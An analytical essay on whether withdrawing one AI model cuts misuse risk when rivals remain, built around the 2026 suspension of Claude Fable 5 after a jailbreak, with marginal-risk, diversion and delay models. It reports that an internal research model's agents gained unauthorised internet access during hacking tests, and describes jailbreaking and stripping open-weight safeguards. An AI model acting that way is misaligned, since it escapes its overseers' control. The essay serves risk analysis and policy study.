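# Does withdrawing one AI model reduce risk when comparable models remain available?

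## The question, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 that raised it

AI developers sometimes withdraw a model that the public is already using. Most withdrawals are routine, since companies retire old models as newer ones come out. A few are made for safety, because the developer or a government concludes that people could do serious harm with the model. How much risk this removes depends partly on what else is available. If competitors sell models of about the same ability, or if anyone can download one, a person with harmful plans may use another model, and the withdrawal may mainly affect ordinary users. The question became practical in June 2026, when a US government order led the American company Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public, for nearly three weeks. The research firm Gartner, cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic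 crackdown* (2026), noted that no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using.

### The suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted model. Both run on the same underlying model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) but differ in their safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans that limit what users can get from a model. When a user asked Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker Anthropic model. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, but only a small group of vetted organisations that defend software and infrastructure could use it. In April, Anthropic had limited an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to such organisations because it considered models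 of this class too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), the company's head of product management said it had become more confident in its guardrails by June.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) uses interviews with people on several sides to reconstruct what followed. Amazon notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, including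 those of other companies. The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a formal letter shortly after 5 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called this use of export law novel, because the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving the technology itself, is not an export. The letter did not ban the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to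 them while keeping its other models available.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that Anthropic had trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which then go to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records that within days some users were complaining of restricted coding help and refusals on basic biology questions. The restored Fable 5 was therefore somewhat less useful, and perhaps somewhat safer, than the version Anthropic had switched off.

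### What the two sides said

The government never published the order or its reasons, which Just Security criticised in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. What is known of its position comes from mostly unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, and from posts by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. The government was apparently concerned about the jailbreak. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that another company's claim to have broken the safeguards had alarmed the administration, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, possibly within weeks. The government may also have been concerned about China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported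 a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but it relied on one unnamed person for this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order.

The accounts also conflict on how the order came about. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A person close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had received 90 minutes' notice and no earlier warning of a security threat.

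Anthropic objected mainly that comparable models remained available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, it described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It wrote that the flaws found this way were few, minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It later tested a range of models on the tasks in Amazon's report and said the results supported this. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would, if done consistently, halt new releases across the industry.

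Anthropic was an interested party. It had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed for a stock market listing, and its rivals' models remained on sale while Fable 5 was down. The claim that those models could do the same things was also the one most likely to get Fable 5 back on sale. Anthropic's interest does not make the claim false, and nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts said something similar in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, which Bracy quotes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. They wrote that Anthropic's models were "quite good at finding flaws" but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

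An administration official told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic had compared what the jailbreak actually produced with what other models could produce, while the official was comparing whole models, including everything Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed more badly. Anthropic largely agrees with the official on that wider comparison, since it describes Mythos 5, the same underlying model, as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. The dispute is therefore about how much the jailbreak could unlock. If it unlocked only routine tasks, misusers lost very little when Fable 5 was withdrawn, but if someone could have widened it, they had no equal model to switch to. Anthropic maintained that no tester had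 found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a broad range of harmful abilities, though it expected that someone eventually would.

### Withdrawal, withholding and the kinds of model

Withdrawing a model means taking it offline, temporarily or permanently, for all or most of its users after it has been deployed. Fable 5 is a clear case. Withholding a model means not releasing it once it is finished. Anthropic came close to this in April with Mythos Preview, which the general public never had access to.

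Only some models can be withdrawn effectively. Users reach a closed model, such as Fable 5, through servers run by its developer or a partner, who can cut off access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training produces) and run the model on suitable hardware. Its developer can stop offering the file, but existing copies keep working and can be shared. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, makes the same distinction in terms of export law, where a hosted model gives users abroad access to a capability but the technology itself stays in the country.

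A substitute is another model or tool that is good enough for a user's particular task, which matters more than any general ranking. Opus 4.8 may be an adequate substitute for a programmer tidying up a website or someone looking for the simple flaws in Amazon's report, but a poor one for an attacker who needs to chain several unknown flaws into a working intrusion. The baseline is all the other models and tools against which an analyst measures what one model adds.

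### Marginal risk

Anthropic's objection is an instance of reasoning about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other available models and tools. The standard account of it for AI comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wrote during an argument over whether developers should publish model weights at all. Studies had shown, for instance, that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the same information was on the public internet, so that the demonstration by itself could not show that the model had made anyone less safe. They proposed that an analysis of any misuse should go through six steps, which they adapted from the way computer security specialists model threats:

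1. Threat identification. The analyst names a specific misuse, the way someone would carry it out, and the likely culprits, since a lone hacker and a state agency differ in methods and resources.
2. Existing risk. The analyst establishes how much of this harm there is without open models. Phishing and disinformation, for example, were common before them.
3. Existing defences. These include technical measures such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
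4. Evidence of marginal risk. Only now does the analyst ask what the model adds. A model that repeats material from Wikipedia duplicates a risk that was there before, whereas one that people can adjust to make sexual images of a particular person creates a new one.
5. Ease of defending against the new risk. Defences can improve in response, sometimes with the help of the same models.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion rests on, such as a forecast of how capable or how cheap models will become.

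The results can differ sharply between misuses. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable added risk, and no easy defence, for sexual images made without the subject's consent. They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Their judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024 and no longer describes the leading models well. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. The method does not depend on that judgement, but a finding of low marginal risk evidently goes out of date quickly.

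How much risk a model adds depends heavily on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with the world as it stands and with hypothetical alternatives, such as releasing the same model in closed form. They warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because its safeguards may be easy to get around. A jailbroken Fable 5 adds a good deal compared with web search and conventional hacking tools, but it may add nothing compared with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on the tasks that Amazon tried.

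Kapoor and colleagues designed the framework to inform decisions about release, and they acknowledged its limits. It offers no way to weigh a model's benefits against its added risk, covers only kinds of misuse that people have already thought of, and does not make separate companies coordinate. Analysts still use the idea. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each open-weight release with existing tools and closed models, and notes that most current evaluations still don't do this systematically.

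### From release to withdrawal

Withdrawing a model does not necessarily remove the same amount of risk that releasing it added, because deployment changes the situation before anyone decides whether to withdraw it.

Users have come to rely on the model, so the benefits that the framework leaves out are no longer hypothetical. Anthropic described a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and the British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals had been piloting it. After only three days on the market, users cannot have relied on it very heavily, and Anthropic's figure probably counts everyone who could have used the model. Removing a model that companies had built into their daily work for a year would be much more disruptive.

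A decision to withdraw a model can also draw on evidence from real use, whereas a release decision has to rest on tests and forecasts. The developer of a closed model can examine what people have asked of it, and Anthropic had required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. On 12 June it said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of concern that had led to a harmful result. This evidence is relevant but limited, because three days is a short time for harm to come to light and outsiders could not examine the company's records.

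Finally, a closed model can be restored, so withdrawing one by mistake leaves its users without it for some weeks, whereas releasing open weights is irreversible. A government can therefore suspend a closed model temporarily while the developer repairs a safeguard or defenders patch their systems. The official who spoke of hardening government systems seems to have had the second purpose in mind. A short suspension should then be compared with repairing the model while it stays online. The suspension of Fable 5 prevented whatever misuse would have taken place on it between 12 June and the arrival of the new filter, minus the misuse that people carried out by other means.

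That quantity is the direct effect of a withdrawal, and it depends on what people do when they lose access to the model. A withdrawal may also change the behaviour of people who never used the model, for example by showing rivals and customers what a developer will give up for safety, or by establishing what a government can demand. These indirect effects can occur even if the withdrawal prevents no attacks, and the evidence for them is what other companies and governments do afterwards. They also depend on who made the decision. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 under protest and under threat of criminal and civil penalties, so the shutdown is little evidence of whether it would willingly sacrifice revenue. The order is better evidence about the government. One person familiar with the matter told Axios the next day that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

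## Calculating the net effect: who moves, to what, and who is only delayed

An analyst can calculate the direct effect of a withdrawal on misuse with a simple formula:

harm avoided = N × (h₀ − Σ dⱼhⱼ)

N is the number of misuse attempts that people would have made on the withdrawn model. The expected harm of each attempt, h₀, is its chance of success multiplied by the damage a success would do. The diversion share dⱼ is the fraction of attempts that move to substitute model j, and hⱼ is the expected harm of an attempt there. Σ adds up the products dⱼhⱼ for all the substitutes. Abandoned attempts add nothing to the sum. People also use capable models to find and fix weaknesses, so the analyst then subtracts the protection lost through the withdrawal.

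### Estimating the terms

The misuse terms are standard in risk analysis. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues estimate how many people or groups carry out a given kind of attack, how often each tries in a year, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. N is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes in a year, and h₀ is the chance of success multiplied by the damage. Because data on harm caused by AI are scarce, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each quantity, then combine the answers by simulation.

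Their baseline is an attacker who uses little or no AI, whereas a study of a withdrawal needs a baseline attacker who can use the remaining models and tools. Absolute numbers are also hard to justify. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion study, treats this as a separate difficulty for attacks that unskilled people could not attempt before they had AI. An analyst does not need N to tell whether misuse rises or falls, since that depends only on whether h₀ is larger than the sum, but does need it to weigh the misuse avoided against the protection lost.

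The diversion share comes from the economics of mergers. The US Department of Justice defines a diversion ratio as the fraction of a product's lost sales, after a price increase or a similar change, that goes to a particular competing product. The economists Conlon and Mortimer treat diversion after a small price change and diversion after a product disappears as separate measures. A higher price mostly drives away the customers who cared least about the product, while a withdrawal also forces out those who liked it best, and they may choose different replacements. So what users do when a model becomes more expensive may not predict what they do when it is withdrawn.

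Analysts also have to decide whether to count people or attempts. In *The Diversion Story*, ten Kate and Niels (2014) showed that economists had used the diversion ratio in two senses, as the share of departing customers who go to a competitor and as the competitor's extra sales divided by the sales lost. The two can differ widely for misuse. Suppose 100 people each made ten attempts on the withdrawn model, and 50 of them move to a rival that never bans accounts and make forty attempts each there. Half the misusers have moved, but the rival gains 2,000 attempts, twice the 1,000 that the withdrawn model lost. The formula counts attempts, so the diversion share here is 2, not 0.5.

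### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. People would have made 1,000 misuse attempts on a model, and every success does one unit of harm. After the withdrawal the attempts divide as follows:

| What happens to the attempts | Attempts | Success rate | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People abandon them | 300 | – | 0 |
| They move to a rival's closed model | 500 | 3% | 15 |
| They move to an open-weight model | 200 | 2.5% | 5 |
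| Total | 1,000 | – | 20 |

If 4% of attempts on the withdrawn model would have succeeded, causing 40 harms, the withdrawal halves the harm to 20. If strong safeguards would have held the success rate to 1%, or 10 harms, the withdrawal doubles the harm to 20 because it sends misusers to models that help them more. At a success rate of 2%, the withdrawal would leave the total harm unchanged.

That rate is lower than either substitute's success rate because 30% of the attempts stop. Even if both substitutes had been as useful to misusers as the withdrawn model, the withdrawal would have removed 30% of the harm. A withdrawal can therefore reduce harm when comparable models remain available, because finding another model, opening an account and learning how to get round its safeguards all take some effort.

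However, the people who give up are probably less dangerous than those who carry on elsewhere. Suppose that in the 4% case only 1% of the 300 abandoned attempts would have succeeded. Those attempts account for 3 of the 40 harms, and the people who carry on account for the other 37. If the substitutes served those people equally well, the withdrawal would prevent 3 harms rather than the 12 expected from a simple 30% reduction. An analyst should therefore estimate hⱼ for the people who move, who are likely to be more skilled and determined than the average misuser.

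### The effect of safeguards

h₀ measures what misusers get from a model with its safeguards in place, which can be much less than the model is capable of. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, yet Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as uniquely attractive to attackers and says that Fable 5 offered them no unique offensive ability. Fable 5's classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, blocked clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones and a wide margin of probably harmless ones. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, h₀ was low for Fable 5, and the suspension may have sent some misusers to models that were easier to misuse.

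An average can obscure a small chance of a much worse outcome. In the invented example, suppose safeguards hold the success rate to 1%, but it rises to 10% if someone discovers and shares a universal jailbreak. The withdrawal reduces expected harm if the chance of such a jailbreak is above about 11%. A universal jailbreak would probably also make each success more damaging, which would lower that threshold. Anthropic and the administration official who judged Fable 5 against Mythos disagreed, roughly, about how likely and how harmful such a jailbreak would be.

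After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and its four criteria cover part of the same calculation. Capability gain, which is close to the difference between h₀ and hⱼ, is how far a jailbreak takes the attacker beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models. Breadth is the number of offensive tasks the jailbreak unlocks. Ease of weaponisation is the effort needed to turn it into an attack. Discoverability is how easily people can obtain the technique, which affects how many attempts there will be. Anthropic designed the scale to decide how urgently developers should respond. It leaves out how many attackers would switch models and what defenders would lose, so a high score alone would not justify taking a model offline.

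### Who can move to an open-weight model

Nobody can recall open-weight models, so their availability limits what withdrawing a closed model can achieve. However, not every misuser can use the most capable ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so it expects well-resourced groups to account for most of the misuse risk from these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise expects many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, and it identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern.

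However, one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with many others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that fine-tuning has already disabled the safeguards of thousands of open-weight text models. A casual misuser may only have to find and download one that runs on ordinary hardware. The diversion share to open models therefore probably varies with the task, and may be high where a small model is good enough but low where only the largest will do.

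Misuse also becomes harder to detect when it moves to a downloaded model. The developer of a closed model can spot a pattern of abuse, ban the account and repair the safeguard that failed, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with their copies. A misuser can therefore keep trying. An analyst who compares only the success rates of single attempts will underestimate the harm from misusers who move to open-weight models.

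### The protection that defenders lose

Defenders can switch models too, so their loss should be calculated the same way, as the number of protective uses multiplied by the difference between what each achieved with the withdrawn model and what it achieves with whatever defenders use instead. In the 4% case above, the withdrawal avoids 20 harms. If it also prevents defensive work that would have averted 25, the net result is five more harms than if the model had stayed online.

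The security experts who wrote to the government about Fable 5 argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers could make full use of such models. She expected a blunt restriction to slow patching and push some users into less transparent workarounds.

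The best evidence of what defenders stood to lose comes from Mozilla, the developer of Firefox. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla's team used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in one Firefox release, whereas earlier work with the weaker Opus 4.6 had found 22 security-sensitive bugs. The comparison was not controlled, and the team may have searched harder or in different places the second time, but it suggests that an older model can be a poor substitute for a newer one when defenders face a difficult task.

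Mozilla's results came from a Mythos model, and Fable 5 on its own probably offered much less protection. Fable 5's classifiers treated requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous and blocked them, so Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout, was already handling such requests. Most of the protection lost because of the order was therefore probably due to the withdrawal of Mythos 5, which even the first trusted partners went without for two weeks. The case for withdrawing Mythos 5 was also weaker, because the public already had no access to it.

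Lost protection also raises hⱼ for all the substitutes. Once a defender repairs a flaw, no attacker can exploit it, whichever model they use. If defenders find the flaw three weeks late, attackers using any of the substitutes have three more weeks to exploit it.

### Delay, and who is delayed most

The formula treats an attempt as either abandoned or moved, but someone who has no substitute today may have one in six months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this delay. It compares four policies for a developer that has finished an AI model with both harmful and beneficial uses: controlled access through the developer's servers, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

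The people who might use the model fall into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Defenders, the many organisations and software maintainers who protect systems, often lack those routes. Opportunistic misusers mostly use whatever is easy to reach.

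Commey assumes that under restriction each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so waiting times are exponentially distributed with an average of 1/λ. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 12.6 and 17 months.

Proposition 1 covers the whole period of restriction and discounts later access at a rate ρ. A group that finds substitutes at rate λ has one for a share λ/(λ + ρ) of that discounted period. This share rises with λ, so restriction leaves adversaries with more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. With Commey's baseline ρ of 0.35 a year, the share is 73% for sophisticated adversaries and 67% for defenders.

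Proposition 2 concerns a particular date. If having the model is worth q to a group, then open access adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at time t, compared with restriction. The factor e^(−λt) is the probability that the group still has no substitute. At Commey's baseline rates it takes these values:

| Time since the restriction began | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
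| 19 days (the length of the Fable 5 suspension) | 95% | 96% |
| 6 months | 62% | 70% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% |

After six months, access still gives sophisticated adversaries 62% of its full uplift and defenders 70%. Commey's baseline assumes the model is somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10 against 0.95), so in absolute terms adversaries gain slightly more from access until about seven months have passed, after which defenders gain more. Opportunists find few substitutes, so access keeps nearly all its value to them throughout. Restriction is therefore most effective against the people with the least skill and fewest resources, and its effect on sophisticated adversaries fades fastest.

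Commey also derives a threshold at which open release becomes better than control. Control keeps less from adversaries when they find substitutes faster. Release is better when λ/(λ + ρ) for adversaries exceeds θ, which is the net harm release would do if adversaries had no other route, divided by the total harm they could do with permanent access. If θ is one half, the threshold is adversaries finding substitutes at a rate of 0.35 a year, or after an average wait of nearly three years. If opportunists would do enough damage, or if the losses from irreversible release are large enough, there is no threshold and control remains better however fast adversaries find substitutes.

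The same reasoning applies when a hostile state already has an adequate substitute. Control then takes nothing from that state, and Commey concludes that control is justified only if the other misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders give up.

Commey then compared the four policies across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. The result for controlled access depended heavily on the amount of opportunistic misuse. It was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least such misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. How quickly adversaries found substitutes had a smaller effect. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of combinations in the slowest quarter of the range and 12.9% in the fastest. Commey warns that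 these percentages are not probabilities. They depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs, and widening those ranges raised the share for controlled access from 7.7% to 32.3%.

The rates are also illustrative, because nobody has measured how long each group takes to find an adequate substitute. Researchers have estimated how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but a particular group may need more or less time to put a new model to use. Commey's account of a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows that capable defenders can sometimes switch quickly. When the company's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself, which a small hospital probably could not have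 done.

Commey models withholding, so applying his results to withdrawal is an inference. Even under his most restrictive policy, approved users keep hosted access, which Fable 5's users lost entirely. He also assumes that nobody has a substitute at first, but rival models are usually on sale when a model is withdrawn. If a share s of misusers can switch at once, the withdrawal initially affects only the remaining 1 − s, and the percentages in the table apply to that group. For the simple flaws in Amazon's report, Anthropic in effect claims that s was close to 1. For attacks that need the full ability of Mythos, s may have been close to 0, in which case a three-week suspension would have delayed nearly everyone who had found a way past the safeguards.

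Two other differences make withdrawal less effective than the calculation implies. People who used the AI model before it was withdrawn keep what they made with it, such as a working exploit or a list of flaws. And when a competitor releases a new model, every group may gain a substitute on the same day, but the calculation assumes constant rates, which rule this out.

### Using the delay to prepare

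A delay is more valuable if defenders use it to protect themselves, as the official who wanted to harden government systems apparently intended. Commey calculates the chance that selected defenders, who have the model while others do not, finish deploying protection before adversaries find a substitute and before public release. In his baseline, they take nearly five months on average. At that speed, they would have about a 12% chance of finishing within 19 days, and most defenders did not have the model during the suspension. A few weeks may be enough to repair one known flaw or retrain a filter, but that is a short time to secure a large organisation.

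*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this contest between attackers and defenders in more detail, as a game. An AI developer first decides when each side will get a new model. A defender and an attacker then compete over up to three software flaws, in rounds that each represent a week. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. Each step has some chance of succeeding in a given week, and better AI models raise that chance.

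The defender's route is longer, which is why the gap between the two sides matters more than the level they share. For Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chances are 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. From these rates one can work out the average times for a single flaw:

| Models in use | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
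|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but the attacker still finishes first. The defender gets ahead only when the attacker is left with the older model. Even then, the patch takes about nine more weeks to reach all users, an estimate Landolt and colleagues base on industry figures for how long companies take to fix flaws.

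The full game gives a similar result. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's welfare hardly changed, moving from −13.79 to −13.22. A loss of 1 is a week's damage from one unpatched flaw. When only the defender had Mythos Preview, welfare improved to −9.47 and the attack frequency was 0.26. The developer's best policy was to give defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks before everyone else. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates within their range of uncertainty, for this release and three earlier ones, early access for defenders remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of runs.

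They also consider an embargo, in which neither side gets the new model. A withdrawal that affects everyone is similar. It returns both sides to an older model, which slows both attacks and patching, so in their analysis the defender gains little. If attackers can then switch to a good substitute and defenders cannot, perhaps because company rules or procurement delay them, attackers gain an advantage.

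Before 12 June, Anthropic had already created the kind of gap between defenders and attackers that Landolt and colleagues recommend, by giving Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations. The jailbreak meant attackers might be able to close that gap, and the order responded by withdrawing the model from both groups. On this reasoning, suspending Fable 5 but leaving Mythos 5 with its trusted users would have provided more protection with the same loss to the public.

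The calibration is weak, however. Nobody has measured the weekly success rates, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results and other published evidence. They had no public data on what a delay costs a developer, so they chose a figure, and the best length of early access depends on it. Commey's baseline, which uses different assumptions, gives a best window of 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum he allowed, so neither length is a reliable guide to policy.

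The game's most serious limitation for withdrawals is that it has only one developer. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work, so their attackers can never obtain an equally good model from a rival. If they could, early access for defenders would create no gap and bring no benefit in the game. The result therefore holds only while the AI model is clearly ahead of everything else attackers can get.

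### Misuse and model-specific risk

Misuse can move to another model because someone who wants to do harm can look for another tool. Other risks come from how a particular model behaves, for instance if it takes actions that nobody authorised. A substitute may not behave that way, so users may avoid the risk by switching. The intrusion at Hugging Face is an example. Commey recounts that OpenAI's investigation traced it mainly to an internal research model. During tests of their hacking abilities, the model's agents had collaborated and gained internet access without authorisation. That model was never on public sale, but a deployed one could behave similarly.

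The same formula works for model-specific risk if N counts all uses of the model, not just malicious ones. In another invented example, people give a model a million tasks a month, and one in 10,000 causes harm, for a total of 100 harms. If the model is withdrawn and 90% of the tasks move to a rival that causes harm once in 100,000 tasks, the monthly total falls to 9. Plentiful substitutes make a faulty model easier to withdraw because users can keep working, but they reduce how much a withdrawal does to prevent misuse.

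This depends on whether the substitute lacks the fault. If the rival model caused harm as often as the first, there would still be 90 harms. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that many applications may be built on a few open base models, so one unresolved flaw can cause failures in all of them. Users who move to another version of the same model may well still have the problem. A model trained separately by a different company is probably a safer choice, although companies that use similar methods can produce similar faults. With open weights, a corrected version helps only those who install it.

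The jailbreak of Fable 5 had elements of both kinds of risk. The weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, and rival models did not necessarily share it. But the harm the government feared required an attacker, who could try the same attack with another model. If Fable 5 had been breaking into computers without anyone asking it to, Anthropic's point that other models could find the same flaws would not have justified keeping it online.

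## The argument that one developer's withdrawal makes no difference

If every misuser would move to an equally useful substitute, a developer prevents no misuse by withdrawing its model, and may conclude that it has no reason to do so. The argument has five steps:

1. The harm will occur if any comparable model is available.
2. Other comparable models are available, and will remain so whatever this developer does.
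3. Withdrawing this model therefore changes nothing.
4. A developer has a reason to withdraw a model only if that changes what happens.
5. This developer therefore has no reason to withdraw its model.

Philosophers discussed this argument long before it came up in AI. Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, thought it very hard to challenge for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences. One of his examples is a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that someone else will take if the first candidate declines. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover accepted that an action that truly makes no difference is not wrong, but thought people often claim that an action makes no difference when it does.

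### Whether one available model is enough

Some developers' safety policies rely on the closely related claim that a company adds no risk by weakening its safeguards once a rival offers an equally capable and less protected model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that, for misuse, this claim holds only under certain conditions, and the same conditions apply to a withdrawal.

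Withdrawing a model makes no difference only if misusers know that a rival model can help them. Some may not, and may keep using a better-known but less capable model. Misusers must also be able to switch easily. Williams and colleagues think they usually can, though moving from a closed model to an open-weight one may be difficult. Finally, two models used together must be no more useful to a misuser than one alone. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely because models have different strengths. A misuser might, for instance, give the difficult but innocent-looking part of a task to a capable model and the rest to a weaker model with no safeguards. Withdrawing the capable model would then prevent some harm even though the weaker one remained.

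The claim that one available model is enough does not hold for model-specific risk, where each model carries its own chance of causing harm. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second such model could double the total risk. Withdrawing either model would then remove about half the risk, even if the other remained freely available. The blog post *Marginal Risk is BS* makes the same point about laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. A laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic is no less dangerous when another laboratory is equally careless. The post also notes that one model adds much less to the total risk if the others share its faults.

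The argument is therefore most convincing for deliberate misuse by people who know which models are available and can use several of them. Even then, the developer has to be right that its rivals' models are comparable and will stay available. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can often judge this, since published results may exaggerate what a rival's model can do and outsiders cannot see all of its safeguards.

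Rivals may also respond to the withdrawal. Glover described "spirals", in which an action with almost no direct effect influences what others do. For example, a political party that loses a few votes looks less worth voting for, so it loses more. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) likewise separated cases with very many participants, where one person's choice hardly affects the rest, from cases involving a few nations or companies, where one participant's choice may affect the others. *Marginal Risk is BS* counts only three to ten developers of the most advanced models, so each could plausibly influence the others.

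### Five equivalent models

Suppose five developers sell equivalent models, and 100 people each want to use one to do one unit of harm. The table compares two assumptions. Under the first, every misuser can use every model. Under the second, each misuser has an independent 50% chance of being able to use each model, because they may not have heard of it or may fail to get past its safeguards. The expected harm under the second assumption is 100 × (1 − 0.5^m) units, where m is the number of models on sale.

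| Models still available | Harm if every misuser can use every model | Harm if a misuser has an even chance with each model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 96.9 |
| 4 | 100 | 93.8 |
| 3 | 100 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 75 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose five developers each offer a model, and misusers who can use any of the five would cause 100 harms. No harm is prevented until all five models are withdrawn. Each developer can therefore truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would be useless while the others remain available. If all five keep their models available for that reason, all 100 harms occur, although the developers could have prevented them by withdrawing together.

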